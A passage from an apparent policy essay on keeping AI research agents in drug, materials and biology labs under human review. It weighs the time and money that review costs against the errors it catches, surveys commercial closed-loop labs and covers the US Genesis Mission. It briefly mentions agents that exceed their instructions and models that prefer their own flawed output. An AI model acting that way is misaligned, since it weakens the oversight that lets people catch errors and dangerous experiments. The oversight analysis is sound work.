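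Some of the saving came from amounts that the model didn't choose. Extract and DNA made up over 90 per cent of the cost of the published recipe. The robots added fixed, smaller amounts of both to every reaction, with extract at 25 per cent of the volume instead of 30. The reported costs and yields imply that the cost of a litre of the mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and that roughly five sixths of that drop came from using less extract and DNA. GPT-5 did find combinations of the other ingredients that worked well with these smaller amounts.

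A confined assistant could probably have achieved almost the same result. A half-day review before each of the six rounds would have taken three days, less than 2 per cent of a six-month project. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), calls iteration "the bottleneck" in much of life science and presents autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. But this project had only six iterations. Most of its scale came from robots testing thousands of recipes in each round, which they could also have done if a person had approved the designs first.

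The review would also have cost little money by comparison. Smith and colleagues note that reagents and consumables, not staff, are the main cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. A company with such costs can save more by avoiding useless reactions than by dismissing the person who approves experiments.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have closed a different kind of research loop by connecting language-model agents to machines that grow yeast and measure the chemicals in its cells (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). Formal logic and a fixed vocabulary kept the agents' hypotheses coherent. The system, an updated version of Eve, received earlier studies and information about the yeast's genome and metabolism. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*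 that it could identify questions, recommend experiments and revise its conclusions afterwards.

King, the senior researcher, expects such systems to investigate biology much faster than is possible today. However, the university's September 2026 announcement reports no measured speed-up and no comparison with a biologist using the same software and machines. It is good evidence that an agent can work through much of the cycle, but it doesn't show how much time this saves a laboratory. King also considers people essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of the results.

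### Research that needs no laboratory

Physical work limits what autonomy can save in a laboratory, so it should save more when the whole research cycle takes place on a computer, as it does with Edison Scientific's system Kosmos. A scientist provides a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours before it writes a report. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that collaborating scientists judged one long run to be equivalent to about six months of their own research.

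That figure is the average of seven estimates by groups that had seen what Kosmos found. Mitchener and colleagues also estimated the time from the amount of work Kosmos did. In a typical run, it read 1,500 papers and performed 166 data analyses. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, an expert would need 375 hours to read the papers and 332 to do the analyses, or about four months of full-time work in total. This is a fair measure of how much Kosmos does, but a scientist with the same question would probably have read far fewer papers. Neither estimate came from timing a scientist on the task.

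In one test, researchers gave Kosmos unpublished measurements of brain chemicals from mice whose body temperature had fallen. It reached the same main conclusion as the scientists who had collected the data, that the cold had altered how the brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But those scientists had already done the mouse experiment, and the months that Kosmos is supposed to save cover only reading and analysis.

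Kosmos would remain fast even with frequent human review. A 12-hour run of 20 cycles averages 36 minutes per cycle. If a scientist spent half an hour reviewing each cycle, the run would take 22 hours, which is nearly twice as long but still about one thirty-second of the 707 hours calculated above. Nights and meetings would add to those 22 hours and stretch the reviewed run over several days. It would still keep most of the gain over unaided work, and a company would notice the delay mainly when comparing itself with a rival that let Kosmos run without interruption.

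Anthropic used far more agents at once in its search for new enzymes. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. The search took some 20,000 agent-hours, which no person could have matched in a day. But a biologist could also direct many database searches and review the results in stages, and Anthropic reported no comparison of the two approaches.

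How autonomously Claude worked is disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search was fast partly because people knew where to look.

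### Measuring the choice of experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came much closer to isolating one part of the research loop. They wrote eight AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. A human expert or an AI model described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor, within a total of 120 hours.

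The researchers recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each problem, and kept the best attempt on each. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Everyone used the same coding agent, so the difference came from designing experiments and interpreting the results, not from writing code faster.

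The score of 2.3 did not come from skipping approval either. Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the hours when the processor was busy, so a person could have spent an hour considering each proposal without changing the score, provided the attempt finished within the 120 hours. A tool that recommended the same experiments to a user who accepted them all would have scored the same. This is perhaps the most useful result for a company deciding whether to confine its AI, because it shows that a model can improve research a good deal while a person keeps the right to reject its proposals.

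The financial comparison is less favourable to confinement. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour. If an expert spent five hours reviewing the model's experiments, the total would rise to $877. That is still 90 per cent less than an unaided expert costs, but three times what a rival would pay if it skipped the review. Review makes up a larger share of the total cost as agents get cheaper, just as it takes up a larger share of the total time as robots get faster.

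A further test found no sign that the research improved when a single agent both designed the experiments and wrote the code. It should have improved if people are right that an agent learns more by following the work from start to finish. The single agent was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts, compared with 0.84 when the same model worked through a separate coding agent, a difference well within the margin of error. The single agent did cost about half as much. Neither version had a person approving experiments, so even this test doesn't compare an agent with a supervised tool.

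The best experts still did some things better than the models. They first measured how much a result varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The problems also came with a clear score, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. They examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component.

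A pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that better models also speed up research when people stay in the loop. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make an AI training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups kept a human at work, so the gain came entirely from the better model. The study covered only one task, but a company can evidently speed up its research somewhat by upgrading its model, without removing people.

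### When a review pays for itself

So far the arithmetic has treated review as pure delay. A review can also save time by stopping a bad experiment. Let $c$ be the length of the closed loop in days, $r$ the length of the review, and $q$ the share of unreviewed cycles that produce nothing useful because of a mistake the reviewer would have caught. The closed loop completes $(1-q)/c$ useful cycles a day, and the reviewed loop completes $1/(c+r)$. The reviewed loop is faster when

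$$q>\frac{r}{c+r}$$

With a half-day review, the threshold is 7 per cent in the slow laboratory and 33 per cent in the fast one. A chemist who prevents one wasted cycle in ten therefore speeds up the slow laboratory and slows down the fast one. The formula assumes that a mistake ruins only one cycle. Review is worth more if later experiments build on a false result.

At Ginkgo, human review would have fallen well short of either threshold. Software checked every design against the laboratory's rules before the robots ran it, and only two of the 480 plates later turned out to have fundamental design flaws. In one case, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error and filled every reaction with only glucose and ribose. A chemist would have noticed, but would have had to inspect hundreds of good plates to catch the two bad ones. Automatic checks did most of the screening, and Ginkgo's staff had also written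 the robots' instructions, so the model could vary only the recipes.

The results from Kosmos are a stronger argument for keeping a human reader. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79 per cent of them accurate. Accuracy was 86 per cent for statements based on data analysis but only 58 per cent for those that combined evidence from different sources, which are the statements most likely to determine what a laboratory does next. If a company ordered months of experiments on the basis of such a statement, checking it first would add only a few days.

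Having another AI do the checking would save time, but it might miss mistakes a person would catch. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. That last habit would make a model a poor substitute for a sceptical colleague. The tasks involved research and analysis rather than laboratory work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the weakness may not extend to every kind of checking.

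Berkeley's A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American, which gives no details of how anyone measured this. The figure combines the effects of robots, overnight operation and software that proposes experiments. Much of the speed probably comes from automation that a laboratory could combine with human approval. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, values the speed partly because researchers who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions, whereas a three-month wait, he says, makes them lose interest.

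In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials by itself in days. Outside scientists then questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* published a correction in January 2026. The robots did the physical work quickly, but other people took about two years to establish what they had made. Having a chemist approve each experiment in advance would not necessarily have prevented this, because the dispute was about how to interpret the products. Somebody needed to examine the evidence before the laboratory announced its results.

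Checking a result is much harder in biomedicine than in mathematics, according to Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A computer can often verify a proposed mathematical solution at almost no cost as soon as a model produces it, while a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. They describe evidence for the full loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal". They propose that AI continuously compare hypotheses with new results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Where one experiment takes weeks, leaving that choice to scientists would add very little time.

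## What drug and materials companies gain from autonomy, and what they are buying

A patent on a new drug normally lasts 20 years from the application date, and trials and official review use up much of that time. Many countries give part of it back, but a month lost after the application often still means a month less of sales before cheap copies arrive. A delay before the application, while chemists are still improving the molecule, postpones all the income without shortening the patent. Companies also know years ahead when the patents on their best-selling drugs will run out, so they have a deadline for replacing them.

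Replacement drugs have become more expensive to develop. In Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, a study of 20 large drug companies, the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch, including spending on drugs that failed, was $2.67 billion in 2025. That was up from $2.23 billion a year earlier and more than twice the lowest figure since 2013. Forecasters expected the average drug in late development to reach peak sales of $598 million a year, or $353 million without the new obesity and diabetes drugs.

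Much of the cost of developing a drug comes from waiting. Tufts CSDD (2019), a university research centre on drug development, estimated the cost per approved drug at $2,558 million in 2013 dollars. Of this, $1,163 million was the return investors gave up while their money was tied up in development.

### What a month is worth

Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, estimated that each day of delay costs a company about $800,000 in sales, based on 645 drugs launched since 2000, plus $40,000 to run a mid-stage or late-stage trial. People in the industry used to put the lost sales at $4 million to $5 million a day, which the researchers traced to 1993 estimates for a typical blockbuster of the time. The sales figure had been falling, which the researchers had expected because newer drugs often treat smaller groups of patients.

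Companies can also buy time directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) awards "priority review vouchers" to some companies that develop drugs for neglected or rare diseases, and those companies can sell them. Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising* reports that a voucher can cut the FDA's review of another drug from ten months to six. In 2026 Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $190 million, or $47.5 million for each month saved. Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* reports that others sold for between $180 million and $205 million that year, up from an earlier standard of around $100 million. Prices had risen amid fears that the programme would end, so they partly reflect scarcity. Buyers presumably also save vouchers for drugs they expect to sell unusually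 well.

Some of the demand for vouchers comes from companies racing their competitors. The chief executive of Knight, which sold an early voucher to Gilead for $125 million, said a company might buy one to catch up, or to stop a competitor from getting on "a faster bus", as RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported. Sanofi and Regeneron paid $67 million for a voucher to get their cholesterol drug Praluent to market before Amgen's Repatha. They beat Amgen by one month, according to NovaMedica's *How much is first-to-market worth?*.

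All these prices are for time at the end of development, when the drug will probably reach the market. A month saved in the chemistry laboratory is worth far less, because most projects fail and any income is many years away.

The company with the weakly binding molecule shows how much less. With software choosing its molecules, it needed 15 cycles, and a half-day review of each batch added 7.5 days in total. Assume that the project has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a drug, that the launch is ten years off, and that the company discounts future income by 10 per cent a year. A month's delay then costs, in today's money,

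$$\frac{\$24\text{ million}\times 0.05}{1.1^{10}}\approx \$460{,}000$$

The 15 reviews together cost about $115,000 in expected sales, or nearly $8,000 each, which is much more than the chemist earns in half a day.

But the reviews could easily be worth the delay. If the drug were certain to succeed and sold at the average rate for 12 years, those sales would be worth about $770 million today. The reviews therefore make up for the delay if they raise the chance of success from 5 per cent to 5.015 per cent. Both sides of this comparison use sales rather than profit, but the result should be much the same if profit is a steady share of sales.

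A company can count 7.5 days but could not measure such a small change in a project's chances, so a review may look like pure delay even when it is worthwhile. That impression seems a more realistic threat to confinement than the calculations themselves, which at this stage of research mostly favour using a competent reviewer.

### How much the first drug earns

The calculation changes if a rival is working on the same kind of drug, but researchers disagree about how much. Yan (2018), in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, estimated that the first drug in a market has a share about 23 percentage points higher than its followers during its first five years. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* examined 492 launches between 1986 and 2012 and found an advantage of only 6 per cent. The first drug led the market in fewer than half of the drug classes. The pharmaceutical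 data company Evaluate found no reliable advantage in market share across 180 launches over 20 years.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured success at different times. Yan averaged over the first five years, while McKinsey looked at the tenth year after the first launch, when doctors had had longer to try the alternatives. A lead that fades is still worth money, especially to a company that needs income soon because an older patent is about to expire.

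L.E.K. Consulting's *When Is It Too Late?* found that, among drugs that weren't first in their class, those launched within two years of the first averaged about $1,120 million in US sales in their fifth year, compared with about $380 million for those launched later. In the earlier example, suppose the 7.5 days of review have a 1-in-200 chance of pushing the launch past the two-year mark, and that timing explains the entire difference of $740 million a year. The expected cost of the reviews then rises from $115,000 to about $600,000. To justify that cost, they would still need to raise the chance of success only slightly, to 5.08 per cent.

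Timing almost certainly doesn't explain the whole difference. Several companies may pursue a class at once because they all expect it to be lucrative, in which case the early followers would have sold well anyway. L.E.K. Consulting also found 22 late drugs that did better than their launch order would predict. Most were clearly more effective or safer than the first drug, and large companies sold 18 of them. Small companies launched more than 40 late drugs, and none did better than expected.

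A small company therefore has more reason to rush than a large one, which can withstand arriving second if its drug is better. But for either, a better molecule can be worth more than an earlier one, and a tool can help find it. A company would lose more than it gained if it saved a week by dropping the chemist who would have noticed a safety problem.

### Warp and the Chinese contractors

Once researchers have a promising molecule, they often need hundreds or thousands of variants of it. Drug makers have long sent this work to Chinese contract research organisations, especially WuXi AppTec, because they are cheaper and faster. Warp Sciences wants to bring the work to the United States with a fully automated laboratory (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners valued the company at $865 million, including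 the new investment.

The case for Warp is partly political. In June 2026 the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec on a list of companies it considers linked to China's military, although a judge blocked the listing in August. Some drug makers also worry about giving sensitive data to Chinese contractors. But O'Shei (2026), in *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery*, argues that Warp's success depends on whether its machines can reliably make molecules in several steps for no more than it costs to make them by hand overseas.

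Warp emerged in October with about 20 employees and no public product or disclosed customer, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026). It plans to make variants of molecules that customers bring, rather than discover drugs itself. If the customers' chemists also choose the variants, machines will take over only the physical work, while people will still set the question and pick the experiments.

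Warp co-founder Kevin Weil, who previously ran OpenAI's science unit, told Bloomberg that frontier models are not yet changing chemistry as they are changing software engineering and mathematics, because chemistry depends much more on experiments and the models need data from them. Warp's chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves so that the company can train its own models on their work. Its investors are therefore paying for data and robots at least as much as for an AI that can run a project.

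Still, a contractor like this could push other companies to relax confinement. O'Shei notes that a contractor's margin shrinks quickly if people have to step in whenever a synthesis fails or a vessel gets dirty, so Warp has a strong reason to rely on as few people as possible. Its customers will mostly compare price and delivery time, and few will care how many people supervised the robots. If molecules arrive in days instead of weeks, a customer also has more to gain by dropping its own approval meeting, even though Warp has sold it only faster chemistry.

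Other companies are automating the same step. Excelsior Sciences has raised $95 million for a closed-loop approach that builds synthesis into AI workflows, according to Drug Discovery News. Drug makers can also automate their own laboratories. Scientist Live's *Partnership to bring AI-driven lab automation to pharmaceutical research teams* describes software from the French company Iktos that plans how to make a molecule, selects the reactions, finds the ingredients and schedules the work on robots from the equipment maker Chemspeed. The software starts from a finished design, so chemists can use it and still choose the molecule.

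Investors have been enthusiastic about chemistry robots before. In Pharma Manufacturing's *Turning molecule making into a digital workflow*, the chemist Lee Cronin recalls that a group of chemistry start-ups appeared between about 2019 and 2021 and spent huge sums on robots, when everyone thought chemistry would be easy to automate. Large funding rounds reflect investors' hopes, and it may be years before it is clear whether drug makers want what those investors are funding.

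### Closed loops for hire

Amazon is paying for more autonomy than Warp offers. On 1 December 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $100 million on a programme with Lila Sciences, a start-up that runs robotic laboratories. Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026) describes a closed loop in which AI suggests each experiment and Lila's robots run it.

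In the programme, Amazon sets the problems and software chooses the experiments. The first four problems come from Amazon's own business: cooling data centres with less energy, making cleaner fuels for planes and heavy transport, developing packaging coatings that seal with heat, and dealing with tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers. Amazon will own all the discoveries and intellectual property, according to *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

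Amazon won't count a material as a discovery until it works in practice. A coolant, for example, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. The announcement doesn't mention human approval between experiments, but this test would probably catch a coolant that the software pursued because of a misleading laboratory measurement before Amazon relied on it. The test protects Amazon from a bad product, but it happens too late to stop a dangerous experiment.

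Medra, a San Francisco company, offers something similar to biologists. Scientists set a broad research objective, and its "AI Experimentalist" reads the literature, plans the experiments, coordinates the robots, analyses the results and revises the procedure for the next run. The company promises "minimal human intervention while keeping scientists in control of research goals". As described, the scientists limit the question the system works on but little else.

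Medra's laboratory opened in April 2026, after 77 days of construction, and runs a limited set of projects for selected partners, including one funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Bloomberg Law's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025) reports that the company also signed an agreement with the drug maker Genentech to work on early drug discovery. The agreement shows that a large drug maker is interested, but not how much Genentech lets the software decide. Medra also emphasises fairly modest work, such as developing a test and tuning its settings. It says this often takes months, and many scientists would happily leave it to a machine.

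The Chinese company MegaRobo raised $200 million in November 2026, bringing its total funding to $600 million. It sells instruments for preparing samples, growing cells and imaging them, and also runs an experimental service called Megalaxy Lab. Dotson (2026), in *China-based AI robotics biotech firm MegaRobo raises $200M to accelerate scientific discovery*, explains that researchers or AI agents can set up experiments there, send them to the robots, and use the results in the next cycle.

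MegaRobo's customers can therefore decide how much autonomy to give their AI. A chemist can submit each experiment, or the customer can connect an agent to the same laboratory and let it work unattended. MegaRobo is also using the service to test more than 10,000 protein designs in an open competition. A model needs only to propose a sequence to take part, so tools and agents get the same service.

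Atinary, which sells software for self-driving laboratories, opened its own in Boston in February 2026. R&D World's *Atinary launches its first self-driving lab in Boston* (2026) says that its two platforms design, run and learn from experiments continuously with little human intervention. The announcement also says that AI will amplify scientists' decision-making rather than replace them. Both could be true if scientists set the goals and the platforms select the experiments, but a customer would have to ask Atinary whether the work is divided that way.

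Molecule.one, a chemistry company based in Warsaw and San Francisco, makes the strongest claim of autonomy. Its *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* states that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the company's own system picked the research area, wrote and rated proposals, and ran the experiments. The AI also helped choose the research question, which the other companies still leave to people. A second project, with Google's Gemini 4, produced and tested a new chemical process in 31 days.

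Both projects were collaborations with AI developers, who benefit from showing how much their models can do alone, while a drug maker usually just wants the molecule. The company itself calls the work "near-autonomous". These demonstrations are good evidence that AI can take over a great deal of chemical research, but much weaker evidence of what ordinary customers would buy.

### Products that stay closer to tools

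The Japanese drug maker Astellas has perhaps the best-documented system among the large companies here. Since 2019 it has been building a platform on which AI designs compounds and predicts their properties, robots make the compounds, and researchers evaluate the results, often remotely. Chemspeed's *AI designs it. Robots build It. Humans decide* reports that the platform cut the time from an early hit to a drug candidate by about 70 per cent compared with traditional methods. One of the platform's compounds has reached clinical trials.

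Chemspeed sells laboratory robots, so it has an interest in reporting a large saving, and it gives no details of how the saving was measured. If the figure is roughly right, Astellas got most of the available speed with people still making the decisions. A project that once took 20 months would take six. If a closed loop could save another month, that would be small next to the 14 months already saved. But a competitor that also starts from six months might value that month more, since it would shorten the project by a sixth.

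Astellas also had to persuade its own staff. A small pilot group improved the system first, and early sceptics later became daily users. The platform saved time and identified promising compounds that people might have missed when choosing by hand. A company can get both benefits from a tool if its chemists are willing to consider unfamiliar suggestions.

Marketing can make a tool sound much more autonomous than it is. Kahn (2026), in *Perceptic, a startup automating drug discovery end-to-end for Big Pharma*, reports on a London company that raised $12 million in May 2026. Perceptic's "end-to-end" platform helps drug companies assess molecules they might license, choose which diseases to test a drug against, and organise data for designing trials. It uses AI agents to search for patterns in the data, but it runs no laboratory experiments. "End-to-end" here means that the software is useful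 at every stage of a drug's development, while people still decide what happens at each stage.

Perceptic's customers also want to check its work. Its chief executive, Tilman Flock, says that drug companies need to know where the data behind a decision came from, so the system lets them trace every claim to its source. Perceptic was already selling the system to large drug makers, including CSL of Australia, while Medra was still limiting access to selected partners and Warp had no product.

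Periodic Labs has a more ambitious plan, to build an AI scientist. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded the company, which raised $300 million in its first funding round. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, recounts why they insisted on having a laboratory. Published materials data are noisy, papers leave out important details, and almost nobody reports failures. An AI that only reads and runs simulations can produce many plausible ideas, but somebody has to run experiments to find out which are true.

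That is an argument for doing experiments, and people could still approve them. Periodic's first model, Neon, released in September 2026, is a tool that interprets the X-ray scattering patterns researchers use to work out how a material's atoms are arranged. It did better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much more general model, on Periodic's own benchmark.

Even so, Periodic soon ran into a problem that could lead it towards more autonomy. Fedus recalls that shortly after its small laboratory started up, scientists and engineers said they couldn't make sense of all the data and needed help. If a laboratory produces results faster than its staff can understand them, it has to slow down, hire more people or let software interpret the results. Neon does that interpretation, but people who can't keep up with the measurements will find it hard to judge the model's conclusions.

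Isomorphic Labs, which Kahn lists among the start-ups using AI to speed up drug discovery, has built its business on predictive models that grew out of AlphaFold. It shows that an ambitious company need not sell an agent. A good prediction of how a molecule will bind is valuable whether a person or an agent decides to make the molecule, and a competitor with a faster robotic laboratory may still lose if it tests worse candidates. Kahn notes, however, that no drug discovered by AI had been approved for sale by May 2026, so neither approach had yet produced the result that matters most to the industry.

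### Whether buyers want autonomy

The table compares what six companies offer or use. The limits come from the earlier drug campaign example, and the last column shows how far each system had got by late 2026.

| Company | Who sets the goal | Who approves experiments | What can run unattended | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astellas | Its researchers | Its researchers | Compound design and synthesis | In use |
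| Perceptic | The customer | It runs none | Searches through data | In paid use |
| MegaRobo | The customer | The customer or its AI agent | Robotic work, or the whole loop if an agent is connected | On the market |
| Medra | The customer's scientists | No approval step announced | Planning, experiments and analysis, with "minimal" intervention | Selected partners only |
| Amazon and Lila | Amazon | No approval step announced | Choosing and running experiments | Announced in December 2026 |
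| Warp | The customer | No public product yet | Making variants of a molecule, if the plan works | In development |

In every case people choose the goal, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep this limit even if no one persuades them that it is safer. A drug maker that let a supplier's AI choose the disease might pay for a medicine it has no means of selling, and Amazon wouldn't want its laboratory to switch from coolants to another subject.

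Drug and materials companies have much less reason to keep choosing each experiment themselves. The two systems here with established paying customers or long use inside a drug company, at Perceptic and Astellas, leave the important decisions to people. The most autonomous systems are newer and less tested. Buyers may prefer tools, or closed-loop systems may just have arrived later. Six companies are too few to tell which, and most of the descriptions come from the companies themselves and their suppliers.

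Buyers say they mostly want speed, lower cost and something that works. None of the customers mentioned here has asked for a system without people for its own sake. They should be content with a tool that includes a quick human review if it gives nearly the same result, and the earlier calculations suggest that it often will when physical experiments are slow. But a buyer who doesn't care about autonomy probably doesn't care about confinement either. Once the closed loop becomes noticeably cheaper, such a buyer has no reason to pay extra for the review unless it improves the product.

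Colin Terry, a partner at Deloitte, said in 2026 that AI had not yet delivered on its promise to reduce costs and speed up drug development across the industry, and was "probably one of the contributors" to the rising cost per drug. Deloitte blames companies' use of separate pilot projects in separate departments and recommends integrating AI "end-to-end" across the company, though it sells advice on such projects. Integration needn't mean removing people. A company that has spent heavily on AI and seen no return could decide to spend less, but it may well conclude that its review steps are the problem.

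Amazon is preparing to serve both companies that want a tool and those that want an autonomous agent. AWS, its cloud-computing division, already offers drug researchers Amazon Bio Discovery, a service with more than 40 biological models and AI assistants that help scientists pick a model and evaluate candidates. Contract research organisations run the laboratory tests and return the results. In the second half of 2027, AWS plans to start offering the system behind Amazon's closed-loop laboratories to drug makers and to chemical, energy and materials companies. A drug maker that no longer wants to approve each batch will then be able to move from the tool to the agent without changing supplier.

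## What governments are racing for

Companies that buy scientific AI mostly want a product sooner. Governments want new drugs and materials too, but they also compare their laboratories with those of other countries. An official who expects a rival to pull ahead may see a delay for human review as a threat to national security. In the United States, the fear of falling behind is part of the official case for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI that President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which owns most of the country's national laboratories, leads the programme.

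### The founding order

In his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump declares that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order requires the Secretary of Energy to build a shared computing platform. Much of it consists of tools, such as predictive models, simulations and programs for improving designs, but it must also provide AI agents to "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows", explore possible designs and evaluate experimental results. The platform must include equipment for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing". The Secretary had 240 days to find out which federal laboratories had robots capable of "AI-directed experimentation".

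These parts of the order would form a closed loop if connected, though the order doesn't use that term. People would still set the overall question, because Trump told the Secretary to list at least 20 national challenges for the White House to review. The order doesn't require people to choose the experiments, and it doesn't limit how long an agent may run. It also doesn't require laboratories to remove people, since "AI-augmented" experimentation could mean a chemist with an AI assistant.

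The order covers security in far more detail than safety. The platform must meet federal rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains, and the department must vet outside users and make them comply with export controls. These rules help protect the platform from spies and thieves, but they would do little about an authorised agent that misreads a result and then orders a month of useless or dangerous experiments. The order has no provision on human oversight of AI. The Secretary's annual report to the president must cover the platform's status, users, partnerships and scientific results, but need not cover accidents or agents that exceeded their instructions.

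The Department of Energy could fill this gap itself. Its review of robotic laboratories has to cover the "technical and operational standards needed", which could include rules on when an agent needs approval. In a March 2026 presentation, the department listed "Safety and Security" among its model-building teams' subjects, along with "Agents" and "AI Self Improvement". Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, and the physicist Kathryn Moler have also written that scientists must use AI to produce verifiable results, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny (quoted in McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). That openness would help outsiders catch a false discovery, but only after the experiments were over.

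### A thousand times faster, or twice as productive

In December 2025 Gil told the House Science Committee that "we just have to act like our lives depend on it". *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil said AI models could already be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. He warned that if an adversary changed how it did science first, it would be "1,000x better", not 10 per cent better.

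The mission's far more modest official aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7 per cent growth a year. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If calculations take up half the time of a research project, making them 1,000 times as fast only about doubles the speed of the project.

So Gil's figures are a poor guide to how far ahead a rival could get, but they help explain why his department is interested in robotic laboratories. Once the calculations are fast, any further time savings have to come from the experiments and the human decisions. He told the committee that the department had already built some workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments autonomously and iterate on the results.

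When a congressman asked how to judge the mission's success, Gil named computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists were adopting them. None of these measures requires removing people from the research process, and adoption by scientists suits a tool at least as well as an agent.

### What the first year paid for

The order committed no money, but in July 2026 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). By October the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) on the first year. Partners had also contributed AI tools and computing resources that the department valued at $2.5 billion.

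The Department of Energy changed its vocabulary during 2026. In July it wrote of "AI-enabled scientific workflows" (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). In October it presented 12 new grants, worth $159 million in total, as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at almost everything. The new grants paid for narrower work, such as a simulated copy of a fusion device and a larger database of RNA structures. Another project, for running and designing particle accelerators autonomously, comes closer to an agent, but it is also confined to one kind of machine. The new name reflects the department's ambitions, or its marketing, rather than how much the systems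 decide.

According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), a first-phase project must demonstrate a research workflow that "incorporates AI" and evaluate whether the AI gives it an advantage. An applicant could meet this requirement with a predictor. Each project gets between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months, which might pay for a few researchers and some computing time but probably not for a robotic laboratory. One of the 21 topics in the call for proposals was AI-driven autonomous laboratories (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026).

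Three published lists give a rough idea of what the winners proposed. The DOE Office of Science's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) covers projects in its biology and environment programme. Berkeley Lab lists projects led by other institutions in which it is a partner, and Brookhaven Lab (2026) lists those it leads or contributes to. The table shows how many project titles mention agents or autonomy.

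| List | Projects | Titles that mention agents or autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and environment programme | 58 | 5 |
| Berkeley Lab's partner projects | 39 | 8 |
| Brookhaven Lab | 37 | 8 |
| All three, without repeats | 117 | 19 |

That is about one project in six. Nearly all the others use AI for modelling, prediction or design, for example to forecast river flows, map mineral deposits or design proteins that bind to metals.

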